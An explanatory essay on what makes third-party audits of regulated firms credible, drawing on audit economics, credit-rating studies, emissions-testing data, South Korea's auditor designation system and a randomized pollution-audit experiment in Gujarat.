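# What makes independent third-party auditors of regulated firms credible

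## What an outside audit is and when its report can be believed

A third-party audit is a check of a firm against a standard by a body other than the firm, its customer or the regulator. The most familiar kind is the financial audit, in which an accounting firm examines a company's books and gives an opinion on whether its financial statements are materially correct. Governments also use third-party audits well outside finance. *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012) describes a wide range of them in the United States. It is a recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises other agencies on procedure. Private bodies check imported food, children's products, medical devices, mobile phones and workplace electrical equipment, and they confirm that goods labelled organic or energy-efficient deserve the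 label. ACUS notes that Congress ordered some of these programmes and that agencies set up others under existing powers.

In such programmes, the regulated firm, called the auditee, generally hires and pays the auditor. People who never meet either of them then act on the result, as when a regulator leaves a plant alone, a bank makes a loan or a parent buys a toy. They usually rely on a clean report, meaning one that finds no violation or material fault. Economists who study auditing have formulated fairly precisely the question of how much to believe such a report.

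### Why regulators rely on private auditors

The most obvious reason for an agency to rely on outside checks is to save money. In *Conformity Assessment*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) advise federal agencies to consider whether they need to do the checking themselves and have the resources to keep doing it. If a private programme already exists, an agency can accept its test results or certificates and reserve agency staff for supervision. Firms may also save money if one check satisfies both American and foreign requirements.

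Under the guide, an agency decides whether to require an outside checker after estimating what Carnahan and Phelps call the confidence point, which is how sure it needs to be that firms comply, given the harm a non-compliant product could do and the cost of proving compliance. Where the risk is low, and penalties and recalls work well, a supplier's own declaration may be enough. The need for a checker independent of the supplier grows with the perceived risk.

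Private auditors also bring specialist skill and can expand to meet demand. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, from aircraft certification to medical software. They described public bodies as more independent but slow to expand. Auditors chosen by the auditee can draw on a flexible pool of experts, but they have a reason to be lenient because the auditee decides whether to rehire them. Public bodies had a larger role where failure would severely harm outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, and where compliance was costly to verify. In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies judge the audit evidence themselves. Stein and colleagues did not measure which regimes work.

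Confidentiality is another reason to use an outside auditor. A firm cannot publish its process data or security details without helping competitors and thieves, so somebody has to examine them in private and publish a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for the companies that develop the most capable AI models. But secrecy explains only why the public needs an intermediary, not why the intermediary should be private. If anything, the cases that Stein and colleagues collected favor a public one, because public bodies took a larger part where the information was more sensitive. Officials can also hold security clearances and legal mandates that a private auditor may lack.

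### Who checks, and what kind of check it is

The usual terms come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard that classifies checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, the firm examines itself or its own product. In a second-party check, someone with a user's interest, such as a purchaser, examines the firm or product. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

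Under the ISO/IEC definitions, regulators that protect consumers are second parties because they represent the product's users, so government inspectors who work for them are not third parties. An outside consultant who acts on the firm's behalf and under its control is performing a first-party check, so being a separate company does not make an auditor a third party. An auditor that the firm chooses, pays and can replace is a third party only to the extent that those powers fall short of control.

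The same standard separates several activities that everyday language runs together. A toy factory can illustrate them.

| Activity | What the checker does | At the toy factory |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measures a characteristic by a set procedure | A laboratory measures the lead in a paint sample |
| Inspection | Examines a thing and judges whether it conforms, sometimes by professional judgement | An engineer examines the guards on the moulding machines |
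| Audit | Gathers information and weighs it objectively against requirements that exist beforehand | A team goes through purchase records, test logs and interviews to see whether the factory follows the safety rules |
| Certification | States, as a third party, that the product or firm has met the requirements | A certifier issues a certificate for the toy |
| Accreditation | States that a checker is competent and impartial | A national body recognises the laboratory |

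A certificate is thus a conclusion, and it can rest on tests, inspections, an audit or some mixture. ISO/IEC add that such a statement does not by itself give anyone a legal guarantee. "Evaluation" is a looser term. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it, whether or not it ends in a verdict against a standard. Usage is not settled. Stein and colleagues let "audit" cover exploratory evaluations as well, and Carnahan and Phelps warn agencies that the terms in legislation sometimes differ from the international ones. It is therefore safer to judge a report by what the checker did than by what the report is called.

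ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An auditor can be independent without being impartial. For example, it may take no orders from the firm it audits but still want that firm to hire it again next year.

Auditors also distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact when its interests do not bias its judgement, and independent in appearance when an informed outsider would see no reason to think that they do. An auditor who owns shares in a client may judge the accounts honestly, but outsiders would still have good reason to discount the opinion. Another auditor may have no visible tie to the client and still soften a finding to keep its business. Outsiders cannot observe independence in fact, so readers have to rely on appearance,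 which is an imperfect guide.

### Discovery multiplied by reporting

Most later work builds on the definition of audit quality that DeAngelo gave in *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981). She defines quality as the market-assessed probability that an auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system" and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name this as one of the two most cited definitions. The other, from DeFond and Zhang (2014), equates higher quality with "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", which describes the result of a good audit but not how the auditor produces it.

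The advantage of DeAngelo's version is that it splits into two factors. Let *d* be the chance that the auditor discovers a violation where there is one, and *r* the chance that it reports a violation it has discovered. The chance that an existing violation reaches the report is then

*d* × *r*

An auditor's chance of discovering a violation depends on competence, effort and access to evidence, while its chance of reporting what it discovers depends on independence. The share of violations exposed is the product of the two, so it can never be larger than the smaller one. An auditor who discovers every violation but reports only 30% of them exposes 30%, as does one who discovers only 30% and reports them all. When both factors are high, a gain in one can offset a small loss in the other, but it can't raise the share exposed above 30% while the other factor stays at 30%.

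Raising the weaker factor therefore exposes more violations than raising the stronger one by the same amount. If *d* is 80% and *r* is 30%, ten more percentage points of reporting expose another 8% of violations, while ten more points of discovery expose another 3%. A regulator who responds to a scandal by tightening training requirements will expose few additional violations if the problem was that auditors kept quiet about what they found.

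In practice the factors are less separate than they are in the algebra. An auditor that would rather not report a violation can avoid finding one by not looking very hard, so weak independence can also reduce the chance of discovery. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, criticised DeAngelo on roughly this point. She had argued that large audit firms are more trustworthy because a firm that cheats for one client risks, if exposed, the income from all its others. That gives the firm a reason to report honestly, but they complained that she had left very vague how it affects the chance of discovering a breach.

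### What a clean report tells an outsider

Suppose an outsider knows roughly what share *v* of firms in an industry violate the rules, and then sees a clean report on one of them. Simunic and Stein worked out the revised estimate for financial statements using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. They assumed that auditors never fault correct accounts, reasoning that an auditor who sees signs of an error keeps testing until the doubt clears up.

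On that assumption clean reports come from two groups: all the compliant firms, a share of 1 − *v*, and those violators whose violation never reached the report, a share of *v*(1 − *dr*). The chance that a firm with a clean report is nonetheless in violation is the second group as a fraction of both:

P(violation | clean report) = *v*(1 − *dr*) / [*v*(1 − *dr*) + (1 − *v*)]

In place of *dr*, Simunic and Stein use a single term, the power of the auditor's tests, which is the chance that the tests detect a material error. If the prior chance of an error is 20% and the power is 90%, the chance of an undetected error after a clean opinion is 2%. Splitting the term in two shows the effect of an auditor finding the error and not reporting it.

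The following numbers are invented. Take 1,000 firms, of which 200 violate the rules, and vary the auditor.

| Discovers | Reports, of what it discovers | Violators it reports | Violators with a clean report | All clean reports | Chance that a clean firm violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 144 | 56 | 856 | 6.5% |
| 80% | 30% | 48 | 152 | 952 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 30% | 60 | 140 | 940 | 14.9% |
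| 40% | 90% | 72 | 128 | 928 | 13.8% |

Without an audit, the outsider would put the chance at 20%. A clean report from the auditor in the top row cuts that by about two thirds. The auditor in the next row is just as skilled but reluctant to report problems, so a clean report from that auditor barely lowers it. If that auditor found every problem but remained as reluctant to report them, a clean report would lower the chance by only about one more percentage point. Yet a single clean report could read the same from any of the four auditors.

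The assumption about false alarms matters little here. If the auditor in the top row wrongly faulted one compliant firm in ten, the figure would rise from 6.5% to 7.2%. The share of firms that violate in the first place matters much more. If the same auditor worked in an industry where half the firms violate, a firm with a clean report would have a 22% chance of being in violation, which is higher than the chance for an unaudited firm in the first industry. The same logic explains another result of Simunic and Stein, that users want a more credible auditor where they think errors are more likely or would harm them more.

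The share of violators, *v*, also changes. Simunic and Stein point out that managers who expect a credible audit have less to gain from misconduct they would need to conceal. Managers who expect the auditor to stay silent presumably have more to gain. If the share of violators rises from 20% to 30% under auditors who report 30% of what they discover, the chance of a violation behind a clean report is about 25%. Because the table fixes the number of violators at 200, it overstates how reliable these auditors' clean reports are.

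### What the outsider cannot see

These calculations require values for *d* and *r*, which a reader of the report does not know. The reader also cannot watch the audit happen. An auditor could describe its procedures or declare that it followed generally accepted standards, but Simunic and Stein regard such statements as meaningless in themselves, because the auditor has its own interests and the reader cannot confirm that the work was done.

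Investors and audit professionals judge audits differently, and the difference matters because an auditor can follow every procedure and still miss a breach. Christensen, Glover and colleagues (2016) asked both groups what audit quality meant to them, following earlier research on an "expectations gap" between them. As Rajgopal and colleagues summarise the survey, individual investors look to the auditor's competence, while professionals look to compliance with auditing standards.

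Readers rely on the auditor's name, which Simunic and Stein argue is rational because an audit firm that has invested heavily in one level of quality finds it costly to change. But the early evidence that investors could tell better auditors from worse was weak. Simunic and Stein cite a test by Nichols and Smith on 51 listed American companies that switched between large and smaller audit firms from 1973 to 1979. Share prices rose for switches to a large firm and fell for switches away from one, as predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant.

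Counting an auditor's failures is of limited use in judging its quality. Even a good audit misses some errors, and a court will not hold an auditor liable for a miss if it did the work the circumstances required. An auditor is liable when its work falls short of what its reputation led readers to expect. In Simunic and Stein's example, a reader relies on tests that would catch an error 99% of the time, but the auditor has performed tests that would catch it only 90% of the time. If the prior probability of an error is 50%, the reader believes the risk of an undetected error is 1% when it is actually 9%. Since strong and weak auditors can both fall short of what readers were led to expect, Simunic and Stein expect successful lawsuits to be about equally common against both. An unusual run of lawsuits may show that an auditor is getting worse, but not how good it was to begin with.

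The direct remedy is a backcheck, in which a second party repeats part of the audit and compares results, as researchers did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Without one, outsiders have to infer *d* and *r* from the arrangements around the auditor. Who selects and pays the auditor mostly affects its willingness to report, as do its other ties to the auditee, such as consulting contracts, shareholdings and the prospect of a job. The auditor's access to evidence limits what it can discover. If the auditee disputes a finding, how the dispute is resolved determines whether the finding stays in the report. Licensing and inspection of auditors can affect both *d* and *r*, provided that the inspectors examine the audit work itself. Public accountability, through published reports, liability and penalties, determines the consequences for an auditor who signs a false clean report.

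## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under client-pays, the usual arrangement, a regulated firm chooses its auditor, pays it and can replace it. An auditor that finds a violation at such a firm has to weigh the fees it may lose by reporting the violation against the cost of being caught if it keeps quiet. A false clean report pays when

π > *q* × *L*

Here π is the profit the auditor expects from keeping the client and *q* is the chance that someone later exposes the false report. *L* is what exposure would cost the auditor in damages, fines and lost business.

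Suppose the fee is 1 million a year, a fifth of it is profit, and the auditor could otherwise expect to keep the client for ten years. It then has 200,000 a year at stake. Future profits are worth less than present ones, and at a discount rate of 10% the ten years are worth about 1.2 million today:

200,000 × (1 − 1.1⁻¹⁰) / 0.1 ≈ 1,229,000

If the chance of exposure is 5%, honesty is more profitable only when the loss from exposure exceeds about 25 million, or 25 times the annual fee. The auditor will also discount future losses, so a penalty that arrives ten years later has to be about 2.6 times as large.

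| Chance of exposure | Loss needed if exposure comes at once | Loss needed if it comes after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 123 million | 319 million |
| 5% | 25 million | 64 million |
| 10% | 12 million | 32 million |
| 20% | 6 million | 16 million |

These figures measure the temptation to sign a false report, and some auditors would not sign one for any fee. They also apply only if an auditor who reports honestly is certain to lose the client. If the chance of that is one in two, the temptation halves, and so does the loss needed to outweigh it. Consulting fees from the same client increase the temptation because they add to the profit at stake.

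South Korea gives a rough idea of how low *q* can be. Its financial regulator reviews a listed company's accounts about once every 20 years on average, according to Asia Today's *Once in 20 years is too late*, so the chance of a review in any one year is about 5%. Researchers at a seminar the regulator co-hosted proposed a review every ten years for companies on the main exchange and every five years for those on KOSDAQ, the market for smaller companies, which would raise the annual chance to 10% and 20% respectively. A reviewer can still miss a fault, and a bankruptcy or a whistleblower can expose one that no reviewer looked for.

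### Reputation as a restraint

The standard defence of client-pays is that an auditor with a good name has too much to lose. This is DeAngelo's argument for large audit firms, and the inequality shows what it requires. Let the auditor have *N* other clients, each as profitable as the one in question, and suppose that a share *a* of them would leave after an exposure. Leaving fines aside, the loss is then *a* × *N* × π. The profit per client cancels out, and honest reporting is the better business when

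*N* > 1 / (*q* × *a*)

Suppose an auditor that covers for a client has a 5% chance of being exposed, and all its clients pay similar fees. If every other client would leave after exposure, the auditor needs more than 20 others for the expected loss to exceed the fee it keeps by covering for one. If only one in ten would leave, it needs more than 200. Large audit firms have more than 20 clients, and often more than 200. But the partner who signs the report may still gain from covering for a client if most of that partner's pay depends on that single large account.

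The weaker assumption is that clients will leave a disgraced auditor. The clients are the audited firms, and they leave only when the investors, lenders or officials who read the report no longer trust the auditor. If a regulator accepts a certificate from any licensed auditor, a reputation for leniency may even attract business.

Clients have sometimes deserted an auditor, as they did Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Scholl recalls this case in the opinion article *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* and adds that governments have since chosen not to let large accounting firms fail, because so few remain. That choice limits *L* for the firms whose size was supposed to guarantee their honesty.

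Credit rating agencies used the reputation argument too. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, cite an equity analyst's report that Standard & Poor's (S&P) claimed in June 2007 that "reputation is more important than revenues". They add that concern for reputation might restrain rating agencies only weakly, because defaults are rare and may come years after the rating, so investors learn slowly and imprecisely whether an agency was accurate.

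### Credit ratings when the issuer pays

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Unlike an audit, it is a forecast, but the commercial arrangement is the same. The company that issues the bond pays the agency, and investors read the rating for free. A better rating lowers the interest the company has to offer.

Investors used to pay for bond ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general change in the bond market cannot explain the rise, because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout.

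The average increase was modest, about 20% of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it cut the issuer's borrowing cost by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. A comparison with Moody's can't show which agency was more accurate, so S&P might have been correcting ratings that were too strict rather than inflating them. But S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If it had been correcting a general strictness, it would have had no reason to single out those bonds.

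Policymakers often proposed more competition as a way to improve the quality of credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested the idea using the growth of a third agency, Fitch, whose share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, so they could check whether ratings from Moody's and S&P improved where Fitch grew most.

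The ratings got worse. They moved closer to AAA, the top grade, and became less closely related to the yields investors demanded. They also predicted default less well. By one estimate, companies with S&P's riskier "speculative" grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with its safer "investment" grades where Fitch had a small share of the market. Where Fitch's share was large, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

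Fitch did not choose its industries at random, so Becker and Milbourn tested whether its choices could explain their results. Ordinary accounting ratios did not predict default poorly in the industries where Fitch expanded, which suggests that default was not hard to predict there. Fitch's growth also did not follow industry profits or the demand for debt. The results held when they replaced Fitch's actual market share with one projected from its position in 1995.

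The reason competition had this effect is less certain. Opinion shopping, which people in this market call ratings shopping, seems an unlikely explanation because Moody's and S&P rated practically every corporate bond that Fitch rated, so an issuer could hardly escape a harsh opinion by leaving one of them out. Becker and Milbourn also consider reputation. An agency is accurate today to protect its future profits, so it has less reason to be accurate if a new rival shrinks those profits. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt ratings, reports evidence of the opposite effect, so the finding for corporate bonds may not apply to every kind of rating.

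Before the crash of 2008, it was easier for banks to shop for a favorable rating on packages of home loans. Scholl describes how banks assembled the loans and paid an agency to certify the package as AAA, and took it to a more compliant agency if the first one's analyst objected. An agency that refused immediately lost its share of a booming market, while the penalties for going along came about a decade later and never threatened its survival.

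The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), a think-tank paper, defends the issuer-pays model against this history. It reports that even among mortgage securities and the more complex products built from them, higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones. It concludes that issuer-pays gives markets a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives.

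Both accounts can be true, because ratings can put securities in the right order and still be too high. Suppose investors expect 0.5% of AAA securities to default, but 5% do, along with 20% of lower-rated securities. The order is correct, but a pension fund that may hold only AAA securities is taking ten times the risk it expects. Becker and Milbourn therefore treat a general rise in ratings as a loss of quality, because regulations and contracts rely on each grade having a stable meaning. A pass-or-fail audit is even more vulnerable to inflated results, because it has no range of grades that could still rank firms correctly.

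### Emissions garages

Vehicle testing provides a much larger sample. New York State, like many American states, licenses private garages to test cars for excess emissions, and the car's owner chooses the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) uses the records of 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price.

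Most of the garages also repair cars, so one that antagonised an owner risked losing much more than the $27 test fee. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate that service and repairs on one common model cost over $2,200 a year. Gross margins on such work are typically 50%, so the garage was risking about $1,100 a year in gross profit. They found that owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages, which, together with consumer complaints, led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109.

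Each additional garage within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this meant that one more competitor got about one in every hundred cars that should have failed through the test. The effect was slightly larger after the researchers accounted for the neighbourhood and the car's make, model, age and mileage, and further competitors added to it up to the sixth.

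Garages in crowded areas might differ for reasons other than competition, such as learning techniques from their neighbours. Bennett and colleagues therefore examined 442 garages that appeared to serve only the vehicles of their own city government, university or utility. These garages have no customers to lose, and they were not more lenient when competitors were nearby. Competition also had little effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners were considerably less likely to switch garages.

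Another comparison suggests that garages manipulated test results by erasing a car's stored fault codes just before the test. Erasing the codes also resets several indicators, which become ready again only after substantial driving. The rules allowed two unready indicators on cars from 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars, so this method was easier to use on older cars. Competition raised pass rates significantly more for cars whose results were easier to manipulate this way.

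Garages that had opened within the past year were more lenient under competition than established ones. They had few customers, could not use low prices to attract more, and faced poor odds of survival. A regulator who licenses new auditors to reduce the dominance of established ones should expect some of the new auditors to attract clients by being lenient too, at least if auditees choose their auditors.

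In these studies, competition makes audits less accurate because the customer wants a favourable result. When auditors compete, an honest one is more likely to lose the client, so the temptation to report favourably is stronger every year. A different customer might prefer an accurate result.

### Users, a levy or an insurer

**Users.** If the people who rely on the report pay for it, the audited firm cannot punish an honest auditor by withholding the fee. But anyone can use a public rating for free, so an auditor funded by subscriptions has to keep its reports from non-subscribers. Many users would also be hard to organise. For example, city residents have the greatest interest in strict emissions tests because they breathe the air, but the garages that run the tests could not bill them.

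Users can also prefer an inflated rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. This is probably because regulation makes investors such as insurance companies hold more capital against lower-rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them earn a high yield without the extra capital. These investors know the risk they are taking, but the depositors or policyholders whose money they invest do not.

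Firms can instead pay a levy into a common fund that selects and pays the auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes such a fund for AI companies, run by an independent non-profit. No single company could then reward a lenient assessor or dismiss a strict one. The plan would still rotate assessors who work with a single company, because familiarity can create dependence even without direct payment.

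The fund has to choose the auditors as well as pay them. If firms paid a levy but went on choosing their own auditors, an auditor who reported a violation would still lose the work. With a fund, auditors have to please whoever runs it instead of the firms they audit. If the industry controls the fund's board, or can reduce its contributions after a harsh report, auditors will learn what the industry as a whole prefers. A compulsory levy protects the fund's income better than voluntary contributions do. Even then, the fund is the only buyer, so it has to decide what a good audit costs without other buyers' offers to guide it.

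An insurer that employs its own inspectors has a direct interest in their finding faults, because it has to pay if a fault they miss causes an accident. The German inspection bodies known as TÜV began on this principle. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected steam boilers and insured them, as Koivula and Tlaie recount.

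This works for boilers because explosions are local and frequent enough for an insurer to price. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that the risks of advanced AI may be systemic and global, which makes them much harder to insure, and that the arrangement needs strong liability law. If the law does not make a firm pay for the harm it does to others, the firm's insurer has no reason to look for that harm. An insurer that demands costly inspections can also lose customers to one that does not, at least until the claims arrive.

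### Assignment by a regulator in South Korea

The remaining option is for a regulator to assign auditors to firms. Researchers have tested this in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, but South Korea has used it for years on much of its stock market. The country had suffered a run of large accounting frauds, mainly in industries such as shipbuilding and construction. According to Asia Economy's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System*, it had already tried requiring firms to replace their auditors every six years, and turned to assignment as a last resort when the frauds continued.

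Under a law that took effect in 2018, a listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six years must accept the regulator's choice for the next three. The same rule applies to large unlisted companies whose owners also manage them. Yang describes the process in *Financial Supervisory Service gives notice of auditor designation for 1,193 companies next year*. The regulator sends the company a preliminary notice in October and a final one in November, and the company then has two weeks to sign a contract with the designated auditor. The company can object if the auditor has a conflict of interest or lacks expertise in the industry. In the first year, it can also ask once for another audit firm, in the same size class or a different one.

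The regulator also designates auditors for cause, for example when a company is about to list its shares or has lost money three years running. The notice for 2027 covered 1,193 companies, 789 of them designated for cause and 404 periodically. The periodic group is the better test of the auditor's effect because its companies are designated on a regular schedule. Companies designated for cause are unusual to begin with, so a difference in their accounts may have nothing to do with the auditor.

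South Korea changed who selects the auditor, but the company still pays. A company that cannot choose another auditor has little power to bargain, and fees rose. Asia Economy's *Excessive Corporate Burden* cites a Korea Listed Companies Association survey in which the average fee of a listed company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021. One company's fee rose from 23 million won to 422 million in one year, according to Asia Economy's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment System*.

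Designation accounts for only part of the increase, because the same reform introduced minimum standards for the hours an audit should take. The Korean Accounting Association, an academic body, calculated that fees rose by 84.1% in four years, Asia Economy reports in *Dimmed Accounting Reform*. Hourly rates rose by 38.4% at the four largest audit firms and by 23.5% at the others, according to the same article, so audits must also have become considerably longer. Companies said that fees had grown twice as fast as hours and accused designated auditors of exploiting their position.

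It is harder to tell whether the audits improved, because nobody repeated them to see what the auditors had missed. Researchers relied on indirect signs. One is the size of a company's discretionary accruals, the part of its profit that comes from management's accounting choices and can't be explained by cash receipts or normal business. Large values suggest that managers are adjusting the figures. Another is how often the auditor makes the company correct its accounts before publication.

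On these measures, the Korean Accounting Association found some improvement at designated companies, which Asia Economy called minimal. Kim and Kim, in *Accounting & Finance*, instead measured how much companies smooth their earnings from year to year. They concluded that periodic designation was associated with better financial reporting, though the effect depended on the type of auditor. *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* (2020) concludes that designation may improve quality for companies that try to manage their earnings. The evidence leans towards a small improvement, but these measures can completely miss a well-hidden fraud.

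Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports a stronger objection to these results from companies. Discretionary accruals fell in the year before the designated auditor arrived, so companies argued that the prospect of a new auditor had produced the improvement, and that any replacement would do, whoever chose it. The first claim is plausible, because an outgoing auditor has reason to clean up accounts if a successor might expose problems in them. The second is less convincing, because a successor the company picked for its leniency is less of a threat than one it had no part in choosing, and South Korea had already found compulsory replacement inadequate.

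The six years of free choice created a different problem, as audit firms competed largely on price for the companies that began to leave designation in 2023. The average audit fee for a listed company fell from 265 million won in 2023 to 246 million in 2026, according to the regulator's figures in Asia Today's *Financial Supervisory Service warns accounting firms over low bids*. Average audit time also fell, from 2,458 hours in 2022 to 2,348 in 2025, according to Park's *Breaking the practice of rehiring executives after accounting fraud*. Lower fees don't necessarily mean worse audits, particularly if the earlier fees were inflated. The fall in hours is more worrying, though it is only about 4% and new software may account for some of it. The regulator has said it will immediately review audits whose hours fall too far without good reason.

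Scholl argues that random assignment removes auditors' incentive to develop better methods, because a better auditor wins no more clients than a worse one. South Korea has begun to address this objection. Its regulator, which does not assign auditors at random, already considers a firm's size and ability to pay damages, and it plans to give more assignments to firms that score well for quality. *Top accounting firms to be allowed to audit larger listed companies* (Seong 2026) describes a July 2026 draft rule that would open the audits of some large companies to mid-sized firms that earn at least 95% of the largest firms' average quality score or rank in the top fifth of their own class. Auditors would then compete to satisfy the regulator, which is an improvement only if the regulator's scores measure whether auditors find and report violations. Researchers' difficulty in measuring audit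 quality is a reason to doubt that they do.

In 2023 the government considered loosening periodic designation by allowing nine years of free choice before each designation or by shortening the designated period to two years. Asia Economy's *Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery* reported that the existing cycle would stay. Edaily's *Regulator opens reviews of low-priced audits ahead of a fundamental rethink of periodic designation* (2026) reports that the authorities will reconsider the system from scratch starting in 2027, because fees rose sharply while some studies could not confirm a gain in quality. The authorities also worry that cut-price bidding will return whenever a designated period ends.

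## An experiment in assigning and paying auditors centrally

In South Korea, companies still pay the auditors that the regulator designates, and nobody repeats the audits to see what they missed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that paid auditors centrally and repeated audits to check them. The researchers worked with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, to reform pollution audits at about half of 473 industrial plants for two years. The other plants kept the existing system as a control group.

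### The old audit market

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Most of these plants hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

The scheme included safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific and engineering degrees and had to be recertified by the board every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

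These rules did not make honest audits profitable. Auditors and people at the plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Control plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably skipped some measurements. According to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), several auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

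The board thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did not follow up on them, but lost the case.

### What the researchers changed

The sample consisted of small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to the reform and 240 to the control group.

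Each plant in the treatment group had to accept an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. The fee came from a central pool raised for the study and covered the average cost of the work plus a modest profit. Engineering colleges, which could not compete for these audits, rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew about these checks, but in the first year the researchers attached no explicit reward or penalty to the results.

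In the second year the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. For each pollutant, they divided the difference between the auditor's reading and the backcheck by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, a measure of how widely those readings vary. This put all the pollutants on one scale, so they could average the differences into a single score for each auditor. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average pay at 45,000.

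Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of control plants, which let the researchers compare reported with actual pollution under both systems.

### What a clean report was worth

The legal limit for suspended particulates, the fine solids and droplets in chimney smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, compared with only 19% of the backcheck readings.

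The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, but the backchecks did not. Bunching alone would not prove that auditors cheated, because plants may clean up only as far as the law requires, or the regulator may have set the limit where most plants could meet it. In either case, though, the backchecks would have bunched there too. Instead, they included many more readings above the limit and also more very low ones. An auditor who only wanted to protect violators would have had no reason to overstate the pollution of clean plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting narrow compliance by default was cheaper than sampling properly. An auditor who took no sample could not discover a violation, so having plants pay their own auditors had weakened the discovery of violations as well as the reporting of them.

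Auditors reported 7% of the control plants as exceeding the particulate limit, but the backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. Suppose there were no false alarms. Out of 100 plants, 59 were in violation and auditors reported 7 of them. The other 52 violators got clean reports, along with the 41 compliant plants, so the chance that a plant with a clean report was in violation was

52 / (52 + 41) ≈ 56%

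A reader who knew only how common violations were would have put the chance of a violation at 59%, so the clean report added almost no information. False alarms would make a clean report even less reliable. If all seven plants reported for violations had really been compliant, 59 of the 93 clean reports (63%) would have gone to violators.

These percentages come from about 74 control plants. The researchers selected some of them because their auditors also worked for the reformed group, so the rate among all control plants may differ from 59%. Particulates were also an especially bad case. The table combines the results for all the pollutants, and its last two rows again assume no false alarms.

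| | Particulates, control group | All pollutants, control group | All pollutants, reformed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit in backchecks | 59% | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit in audit reports | 7% | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 12% | 35% | 86% |
| Chance that a clean reading hid a violation | 56% | 34% | 8% |

In the control group, 29% of all readings were falsely clean. The reform cut that share by about 80%. The 8% in the last column is somewhat too low because auditors in the reformed group reported slightly more air violations than the backchecks found, which offset some of the water violations they missed. For water pollutants alone, the chance that a clean reading was really a violation fell from 34% to about 16%. Some auditors in the reformed group also still favoured figures just under the limit, where 39% of the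 group's particulate readings fell, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

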